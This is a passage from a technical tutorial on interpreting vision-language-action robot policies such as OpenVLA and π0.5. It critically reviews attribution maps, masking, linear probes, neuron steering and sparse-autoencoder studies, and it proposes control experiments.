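Then swap the cards and repeat. Copying makes D positive in both layouts, because 200 is a higher bin than 50. Control makes D positive when the 200 card is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The two effects are therefore

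control = (D_right − D_left) / 2

copying = (D_right + D_left) / 2

where the subscript gives the position of the 200 card. If D is +80 bins with the card on the right and −60 with it on the left, control accounts for 70 bins and copying for 10. The copying term also includes any other effect of the number that doesn't depend on the layout, such as a tendency to make larger movements for larger numbers.

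Two variations help narrow down the source of the action token. The numbers 300 and 700 have their own tokens but no bins, so the policy can't copy them from a card into a command. The instruction to move an object "near the sum of two plus one" doesn't contain the token "3", so if bin 3 still gets a higher score, the answer to the sum or the "3" on the card may be influencing the command.

### Grad-CAM and masking by layer

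In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied two of these methods to OpenVLA. They also tested π0 and their own QwenVLA-OFT, which both produce continuous movements. They sampled 1,500 recorded trajectories from BridgeV2, a dataset of real robot arms, and used an object detector to find the arm, the object it handles and the area where they meet.

First, they computed Grad-CAM maps for the predicted action at each layer. In all three models, the maps for earlier layers highlighted mainly the arm and the object, while those for deeper layers were diffuse and shifted towards less relevant areas.

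They then chose a layer, set the hidden states of some or all patches in the detected regions to zero, and ran the remaining layers to get the prediction. Doing this in early layers greatly increased the mean squared error between the predicted and recorded movements. In the deepest layers, even zeroing all these patches made little difference.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers make too little use of relevant visual information, but some of this decline is unavoidable. Zeroing a patch at layer 25 removes only the information that later positions would have got from it after that layer. Anything they got earlier is already in their own hidden states. After the last layer, zeroing a patch cannot change the movement in OpenVLA, however well the model uses the image. The masking curve therefore shows when the other positions have stopped getting information from the patches,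 and a model in which this happens early isn't necessarily worse.

Their second experiment gives more support to the idea that deep layers could use more visual detail. On four simulated tasks, QwenVLA-OFT succeeded in 65.5% of trials. Adding features from another vision model at the input raised this to 73%, and feeding them into the deep layers, after removing less relevant patches, raised it to 88%. This shows that extra visual features can help in the deep layers of QwenVLA-OFT, but the experiment didn't test whether OpenVLA has the same weakness.

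### What hiding regions does to OpenVLA

*VLA-Trace* masked the camera image during whole attempts at LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 69.5% of unmasked attempts on average. The table shows how many percentage points it lost with three ways of filling the masked region:

| Region hidden | Background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 47.75 | 16.33 | 13.92 |
| Gripper | 52.33 | 8.67 | 34.50 |
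| Whole robot | 69.42 | 66.00 | 66.92 |
| Background | – | 30.00 | 2.83 |

The colour used to fill a masked region matters almost as much as the choice of region. Blacking out the gripper leaves its outline visible and lowers performance by only 8.67 points, while painting it over with the background colour lowers it by 52.33 points. Someone who used only black masks would conclude that OpenVLA hardly relies on visual information about the gripper.

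Hiding the whole robot stops OpenVLA almost completely. *VLA-Trace* calls this a brittle dependence, but OpenVLA's only inputs are the image and the instruction, so it can only locate the hand from the image. An attribution map that highlights the arm may therefore be correct, even when a human would have pointed to the carrot.

The attention maps in *VLA-Trace* also show high attention to these regions. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, 59% of the attention from OpenVLA's action positions to the image fell on the robot or the task's objects, and the most-attended patch was in these regions 96% of the time. Whether 59% is high depends on how much of the image these regions cover. If they covered half, evenly spread attention would put 50% there.

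A further experiment blocked attention from the action positions to other parts of the input. OpenVLA's average success fell from 70.5% to 23.4% when the image was blocked and to zero when the prompt was blocked. The larger drop doesn't show that the instruction matters more than the image, because the prompt comes after the image and its positions have already taken in visual information, which is blocked along with them. The blocked text also included fixed phrases such as "Out:". For π0.5, *VLA-Trace* blocked only the instruction, which lowered success by 1.3 points, but it doesn't report this test for OpenVLA. The masks also left attention between action tokens open, so visual information could still pass between them.

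### Matching human judgement

Makowski and colleagues compared integrated gradients with masking on four navigation models. People marked the important regions in the images for 200 decisions. For each method, the table shows how much of the top 1% of the heatmap fell inside those regions:

| Model | Masking | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 66% | 52% |
| AwareVLN | 60% | 46% |
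| DualVLN | 55% | 42% |
| NaVILA | 48% | 47% |

Masking did better for every model, though only barely for NaVILA. The two methods were almost equal over the top half of each heatmap. Makowski and colleagues suggest that the gradients may weaken as they propagate the long distance back to the image.

The gap may also arise because the methods were applied to different quantities. Integrated gradients were computed for the average log-probability of the output tokens, while the masking score measured how much the robot's path and heading changed. That score comes from *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), which used it on π0.5. Comparing both methods on the same target would show how much of the gap comes from the gradients themselves.

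Agreement with people is also a limited standard. It shows that a heatmap looks reasonable, but if a policy relies on a table edge that no human would mark, an accurate heatmap will score badly.

### Checking a heatmap

The quickest check is to compute attribution maps for two opposite bins, such as 96 and 160, on the same frame. If the maps are nearly identical, they mostly explain why the model produced an action at all.

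The second check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layers, and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the edges and contrasts of the picture, or the method itself, rather than what the policy has learned. A milder version of this test for OpenVLA uses the weights of its base model, Prismatic. If the map for id 31840 looks the same before and after robot training, it is weak evidence about how the policy controls the robot.

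A third check keeps the scene fixed and swaps the instruction, for example from "pick up the carrot" to "pick up the spoon". If the predicted movement turns towards the spoon, credit should move to the spoon too. If the movement stays the same, an unchanged map may be right, because the policy may be ignoring the instruction. *VLA-Trace* edited the instructions for seven LIBERO-10 tasks this way, with very uneven results. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%, while changing "tomato sauce" to "ketchup" raised it from 55% to 60%. Success rates alone don't show where the robot went, so the check also needs the predicted movements.

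The most direct check is to mask the regions with high and low credit and measure how much the expected movement changes. In the three-bin example, removing the carrot's contributions changes the expected movement from 1.32 millimetres right to 0.67 millimetres left. That is a drop of 1.99 millimetres, close to the carrot's attribution of 1.96. Removing the mug's contributions raises the expected movement by 0.65 millimetres, which matches its attribution of −0.65. The values agree closely because the logits in this toy example are simple sums. In a real policy, the analyst should compare the two quantities over many regions and frames, and fill the masks in more than one way.

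Gradients can fail badly at this kind of comparison, at least in policies with continuous outputs. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO-10, for example by replacing "left" with "right" or deleting the whole text. They used gradients to estimate how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in prediction error, then measured the effect for selected layers by swapping in activations from another run. The correlation between estimates and measurements was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5. In several π0.5 layers, the estimated effect of reversing directions was close to zero when the measured effect was large. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for OpenVLA, so it isn't known which of the two models it resembles.

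## Checking a reading with probes and interventions

Suppose the logit lens gives "5 millimetres down" at layer 20 of OpenVLA. This reading depends on the model's output rows and on the table that links token ids to bins, so a mistake in the table or a change of coordinates between layers could produce it. Linear probes and interventions don't need the output rows or the table. A probe tests whether a layer's hidden states encode the movement linearly. An intervention changes the hidden states and measures whether the robot then moves differently.

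### A probe for the movement

Apart from the normalisation, the logit lens is itself a linear classifier. It scores bin b as u_b · h, using the output rows as fixed weights. A probe has the same form, but learns its weights from recorded frames:

s_b = w_b · h + c_b

If a probe predicts the movement on new frames and the lens doesn't, the layer encodes the movement in directions that don't match the output rows. If the lens predicts the movement better than the probe, the probe probably had too little training data, because it could have learned the lens's weights.

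With 256 bins and 4,096 weights per bin, such a classifier has about a million weights for a single slot. When there are only a few thousand frames, ridge regression is a better choice. It predicts the movement as one number and penalises large weights. Grant and colleagues used it on π0.5, and their probes accounted for 97% to 98% of the variation in the movements.

### What probes find in OpenVLA

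In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues probed OpenVLA for facts about the scene and the task. They used a version fine-tuned for LIBERO-Spatial, ten simulated tasks in which the arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. Their code labelled each frame with 224 true-or-false statements about objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and 12 about the action, such as "the gripper holds the bowl" or "the arm should move towards the plate". At each of the 33 hidden states they trained one probe for each group:

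ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

where σ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1.

Probe accuracy was above 90% at most layers for both object states and action states, and clearly lower at layer 0. Lu and colleagues had expected object states to be easiest to read in early layers and action states in later ones, but found no such order. They note that the task may have been too easy for a difference to appear. Apart from the two black bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the target is always the plate.

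High accuracy is also hard to interpret when a statement is rarely true. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did not balance the rest. If a statement is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, so it would pass the 90% mark without using the hidden state.

Layer 0 could provide a baseline. At the last token of the prompt, the hidden state before the first layer is that token's input embedding, which is the same in every frame, so a probe there can learn only how often each statement is true. If the recordings came from that position, the gain over layer 0 measures what later layers added from the image and the instruction.

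### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the answer on its own. With thousands of weights and only 50 episodes, as in the LIBERO-Spatial study, it may find a combination of numbers that fits the training labels by accident. Testing on whole held-out episodes, as Lu and colleagues did, catches much of this. A control task goes further by training the same kind of probe on labels we have no reason to expect the model to represent, such as the real labels in random order. The meaningful result is how much better the probe does on the real labels than on these.

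Jin and colleagues included two controls when they probed OpenVLA for success. They averaged its internal activity over each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) and trained a probe to separate successes from failures. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so chance is 50%.

| Tasks | Hidden states | Only the task's identity | Shuffled labels |
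|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.6% | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 94.2% | 63.6% | 49.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 89.6% | 62.7% | 57.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 89.3% | 53.8% | 48.4% |

Some tasks are harder than others, so a probe could predict the outcome from the task alone. The task-identity column shows how well that works, and probes on hidden states do far better. But the average includes the end of the rollout, when the camera shows whether the object has reached its goal. The probe may therefore be detecting a success that has already happened, so the result doesn't establish that OpenVLA anticipates failure.

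When each frame has its own label, randomly shuffling the labels is a weak control. Real labels stay the same over many similar frames, while shuffled ones change from frame to frame, so a probe would do worse on the shuffled labels even if it only tracked time. A stricter control gives each episode the label sequence of another episode. If the gripper closes about halfway through most episodes, a probe that only tracks time will do nearly as well on the swapped labels as on the real ones.

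Control labels can't show which part of the input a probe relies on. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5 for the fraction of a task still remaining. True labels gave much better results than shuffled ones, even with nonlinear probes that had plenty of capacity to memorise. A linear probe on layer 0 accounted for 95% of the variation. The team also replaced the object in the instruction, for example "pear" with "apple", while the images still showed the robot working on the pear. The probe's output hardly changed, so it probably relied on the images alone.

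A layer-10 probe trained with such swapped instructions did respond to the change, predicting that the whole task remained when the instruction no longer matched the scene. But it explained only 33% of the variation under the original instructions, partly because progress is harder to read at that layer.

The same swap would work for a movement probe on OpenVLA. An analyst could pair each image with two instructions that require opposite movements and check whether the probe predicts the movement OpenVLA outputs. Another useful control is to train a probe on the base model, Prismatic. If that probe predicts the movement equally well from the same frames, robot training didn't create the information. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this comparison for progress. They could already decode it from PaliGemma, but decoded it much better from the models trained on robots.

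### Readable but unused

A policy may carry information that doesn't affect its movements. Grant and colleagues tested several VLAs with different kinds of prompt, including correct, empty and negated ones. Probes on the late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts when it was instructed not to, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal prompt.

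A policy may rely on a piece of information in one setting and not in another. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 100% of attempts with the correct prompts and 96% with an empty prompt. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene allows several goals, it succeeded in 98% with the correct prompts but only 12% with an empty one. A test on LIBERO-Object alone would suggest that the model doesn't use its instructions.

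To test whether a policy uses what a probe reads, one can remove the probe's direction w from the hidden state and run the robot:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / |w|²) w

Grant and colleagues removed the directions found by the movement probes on π0.5, and the rollouts failed. Such a test should be compared with removing a random direction of the same size, because a policy may also fail when an edit damages something other than what the probe measures.

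The opposite edit adds a vector to the hidden state. For a linear probe with weights w, the smallest vector that raises the output by Δ is (Δ / |w|²) w. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this to shift their progress reading by 0.2 at layer 0 of π0.5. Probes on the later layers showed no change, and the predicted actions didn't move towards those from later in the demonstration. They conclude that the policy's progress is readable but not steerable. A narrower conclusion is safer, because the edit is only the smallest one that shifts this probe's output by 0.2. π0.5 might still use progress encoded in another direction, or respond only to a larger change.

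### Steering with word neurons

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* tests whether neurons found by weight projection affect movement. Häon and colleagues picked a group S of neurons whose top tokens shared a theme, such as "fast", and set the activity of each to a fixed value α. This adds the following vector to the hidden state:

δ = Σ (α − aᵢ) vᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

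The first experiments used OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10. Häon and colleagues compared "fast" and "slow" groups of 10 or 20 neurons, with α between 2 and 20 and ten rollouts per task. The hand moved 27.73% further on average with the fast groups than with the slow ones, and up to 148.54% further in some settings.

They report ten matched comparisons, all significant at p < 0.001, with effect sizes from −0.091 to 1.419. An effect size here is the difference divided by its typical spread, and the negative value means the "fast" group moved the hand slightly less than the "slow" one. The significance reported for that case is surprising, because with 100 pairs of rollouts the usual paired calculation gives t = 0.091 × √100 = 0.91 in magnitude, which is well within chance. They may have counted individual time steps as separate pairs, which would overstate the evidence, or defined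 the effect size differently.

These figures compare the two groups with each other, so they don't show whether "fast" neurons speed up the arm or "slow" neurons slow it down. The simulation results also lack a comparison with random neurons.

A second experiment varied the depth of "up" neurons, using groups of three sizes and six strengths:

| Neurons from | Average displacement of the hand |
|---|---|
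| First half of the layers | 0.007 |
| Second half | 0.086 |
| All layers | 0.098 |

The last two conditions overlap heavily. Häon and colleagues list ten "up" neurons chosen from all layers, and their index numbers put nine of them in the second half. It is therefore unsurprising that the two results differ by an effect size of only 0.062.

The direction of the movement is less clear. The paper measures displacement along the Y axis, but gravity acts along Z by default in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind LIBERO. Unless the researchers relabelled the axes, the "up" neurons moved the hand sideways.

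One possible explanation for such a result is that OpenVLA's decoder turns any ordinary word into the largest positive movement. Strong steering could easily push a word above all the action tokens. If ten neurons each have a static score of 0.5 for "up" and steering raises each neuron's activity by 10, the word gains 50 logits before the final normalisation. The hand would then move in the positive direction along every axis, and it would do the same if the word were "down". Saving the token ids would show whether this happened.

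### Low and slow on a real arm

The experiments on a physical UR5 arm used π0-FAST and had more baselines. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 75 episodes of moving a toy penguin into a basket, split equally among low, medium and high heights. For the speed experiments, they used 120 episodes of putting a toy seal on a plate slowly, at medium speed or fast. The training prompts never mentioned height or speed, so the model could not learn directly from the recordings that "low" referred to a low path.

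For each concept, the team set six neurons to an activity of 10. They compared this with making no intervention, intervening on six random neurons, and adding words to the prompt, as in "low place penguin in basket". They ran ten rollouts per condition.

| Condition | Height test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" or "slow" neurons | Lowest paths | Smallest movements |
| "High" or "fast" neurons | Close to no intervention | Close to no intervention |
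| Random neurons | Close to no intervention | Close to no intervention |
| Extra words in the prompt | Weaker effect than steering | Weaker effect than steering |

Häon and colleagues suggest that the normal path may already have counted as high and fast, which left little room for the other two groups to have an effect. The result supports control of each quantity in one direction, but doesn't establish control in both.

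In the speed test, the arm always executed the unsteered action. The team ran the other conditions on the same camera images and measured the predicted movements. This makes the comparison fair at each step, but the "slow" policy never had to complete the task, so its predictions might have changed once its own slower movements affected the camera images.

The random baseline is a single set of six neurons, so it can't show how much the result varies from one random set to another. The random neurons were probably also at different depths from the "low" and "high" ones. Judging by their index numbers, five of the six "low" neurons and all six "high" ones are in layers 15 to 17 of 18, while a random draw would usually put only one of six there. A better baseline would use many random sets from the same layers, scaled to change the hidden state by the same amount.

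Jin and colleagues tried the method on π0.5 with a different task and got a negative result. They set groups of six "red" or "yellow" neurons in the PaliGemma part of the model to steer a real arm towards chips of the matching colour. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the prompt had a clearer effect.

### The direct path to the action logits

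When steering with "up" neurons does raise the hand, it is tempting to conclude that the policy turned the concept "up" into a movement. There is a simpler route. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the steering vector δ stays in it all the way to the output unless later layers cancel it. Leaving out the normalisation, it changes the logit of bin b by

Δz_b = u_b · δ + (effect through later layers)

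The first term does not depend on the policy using a concept. A vector chosen because it raises "up" may also happen to raise the tokens for certain movements. Steering with it would then change the command even if no later layer responded to it.

This is a real possibility for the "up", "slow" and "fast" neurons whose lists mix words with action tokens. The lists for the twelve "low" and "high" neurons contain no action tokens, so the height result is less suspect than the speed result. But a vector can still favour some movements over others even if none of the action tokens is in its top ten.

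The depth experiment doesn't settle the question. A vector from an early layer could also push the output directly, because the hidden state carries it forward. That push might fail because early vectors are shorter, match the output rows less well, or pass through more layers that counteract them.

If steering depends on the direct path, it should fail on π0.5, as it did, because a steering vector in PaliGemma can affect the movement there only through the information that the action expert reads from PaliGemma's layers. But the failure could also be because colour is a different kind of concept from speed, and one negative result on another robot can't separate the two explanations.

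### Removing the action directions

The deciding test splits the steering vector in two. Let U be the matrix of OpenVLA's 256 action rows, each multiplied by the learned scales of the final normalisation. The matrix

P = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁺U

projects any vector onto the space that these rows span, where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse. Then Pδ is the part of the steering vector that lies along the action rows, and δ − Pδ is the rest.

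The rest of the vector has a dot product of zero with every action row, so it can't directly raise one bin's logit above another's. If it makes the final hidden state longer, the normalisation shrinks all the action logits by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Any change in the chosen bin must therefore come through later layers. Most of the vector should remain after the split, because the 256 action rows span at most 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector's component in that space has only about a quarter of the vector's length.

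The experiment then needs four runs from the same starting positions:

1. Steer with the full vector δ.
2. Steer with δ − Pδ, which removes the action directions.
3. Run the reverse, steering with Pδ alone.
4. Repeat the first three with random vectors from the same layers and of the same lengths.

In all of them, the decoder should accept only action tokens, so that stray words can't move the arm. Suppose the full vector raises the hand by 20 millimetres. The other runs could give these results:

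| Without action directions | Action directions alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 mm | 2 mm | Later layers turn the word direction into a movement |
| 1 mm | 19 mm | The vector pushes the action logits, or later layers read the same directions |
| 10 mm | 10 mm | Both parts contribute |
| 1 mm | 1 mm | The effect needs the full vector, for example because of a threshold |

The second row stays ambiguous because later layers also receive Pδ. Two more runs can resolve it. In the first, the analyst steers with the full δ but subtracts it just before the final normalisation, which leaves only the effect through later layers. In the second, the layers run unchanged and the analyst adds δ just before the final normalisation, which leaves only the direct effect.

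π0-FAST needs this second method. Its 2,048 action tokens have output rows in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so if the rows are linearly independent they span all of it. Removing the action directions would then remove the whole steering vector.

An easier version of the test, which works for either model, steers only the image patches and the instruction, not the positions that predict actions. This closes the direct path completely, because the model never uses the scores at those earlier positions, so the concept can reach the movement only through attention. No published study appears to have run any of these tests on the neurons that Häon and colleagues used.

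### Rebuilding hidden states from sparse features

Single neurons are not the only parts one can intervene on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA with 32,768 features, of which about 64 were active at a time. Before studying any feature, they replaced the hidden state h with its reconstruction ĥ and ran the robot on the four LIBERO task sets. Without the replacement, OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0% of rollouts.

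| Layer | Variance explained | Features ever active | Success with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| 31 (the last) | 99.5% | 8.0% | 34.8% |

π0.5 kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tested. Jin and colleagues explain the contrast through OpenVLA's bins. A small error in an early layer can change which bin wins, and each command needs seven such choices. The wrong command changes what the camera sees next, so errors build up over the rollout. In most failures, the predicted movements shrank almost to zero. The arm then stood still, the image stayed the same, and the policy had no new input to get it moving again. π0.5 produces continuous movements, which a small error changes only slightly.

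Grant and colleagues found the same failure independently. Their SAEs explained 87% to 96% of the variance in OpenVLA, but success was zero with an SAE at any layer except the last. With OpenVLA-OFT, which has continuous output, success reached 99.2%, but the average over all 32 layers was 80.1%, below the 95.4% without an SAE. OpenVLA-OFT also predicts all its numbers in one pass, so the bins may not account for the whole difference between the models.

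The bins alone don't fully explain the failure. Neighbouring bins stand for almost the same movement, so a shift of one bin would hardly stop the robot from picking up a bowl. The reconstructions must have caused larger jumps or consistently favoured the bins for little movement. Stray words are an unlikely cause, since the arm stood still instead of lurching.

Variance explained may be a poor measure of whether a reconstruction keeps the information the policy uses. If differences between movements account for only 0.1% of the variation in a hidden state, a reconstruction can lose all of them and still explain 99.9%. To find out what went wrong, one could run recorded frames through the model with and without the reconstruction and count how many bins each chosen action shifts. Mostly one-bin shifts would support the explanation that small errors build up, while large shifts towards the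 middle bins would suggest that the SAE had discarded the information about movement.

### Features tied to events

To study single features, Jin and colleagues used a gentler edit. They set one feature to zero and added only the resulting change to the original hidden state:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here Dec is the second half of the SAE, and z′ is the edited feature list. The edit leaves whatever the SAE failed to capture unchanged.

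The researchers chose features by when they were active, without using words. A program marked the turning points in the hand's path and grouped similar ones into events, such as a grasp or a release. It then ranked features by how sharply their activity changed around these events. Two other rankings used average activity, one near events and the other over the whole task. The table shows the effect of zeroing single features at layer 31, averaged over the top five in each ranking.

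| Features chosen by | Success | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activity at events | 48.8% | −19.2 |
| Average activity near events | 63.8% | −4.2 |
| Average activity over the task | 63.5% | −4.5 |
| Random choice among active features | 68.7% | +0.7 |

The last row alone would be a weak baseline, because a random feature may be active so rarely that removing it changes almost nothing. The middle rows are more convincing, because removing features with high average activity should cause large edits, yet success fell much less. Timing therefore seems to identify features that matter to the policy.

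The features aren't specific to the tasks in which Jin and colleagues found them. On LIBERO-10, suppressing a feature lowered success by 17.8 points on the task its event came from and by 17.3 points on a different task. The team suggests that many of these features serve steps common to all the tasks, such as reaching and grasping. Which features are selected also depends on the SAE. When the team retrained it from different random starting points, at most two of the top five features matched between any two versions.

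It is also unclear whether SAE features work better than other directions in OpenVLA. In a separate test, the team reduced a selected feature to 60% of its activity and compared this with equally large edits along other directions, including random ones. The success rate stayed between 70.5% and 73.0%, close to the unedited policy's 72.0%. The edits were probably too weak to reveal a difference, and the paper doesn't repeat the comparison at the full strength that caused the 19-point drop.

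Layer 31 offers a way to check a vocabulary reading against these results, although Jin and colleagues avoided such readings because they hold that the logit lens doesn't transfer to VLAs. No layer follows it, so a feature there can affect the movement only through the direct path. If feature i has activity zᵢ and adds the vector dᵢ, removing it lowers the logit of bin b by

zᵢ (u_b · dᵢ)

before the normalisation. An analyst can calculate this for all 256 action tokens, predict which bin will win in each slot, and compare the prediction with the tokens that the edited model produces. For a feature that becomes active when the gripper closes, the largest effect should appear in the seventh slot. If it appears in the first three instead, the feature's label describes when it is active, and its contribution to the command is a shift of the hand.
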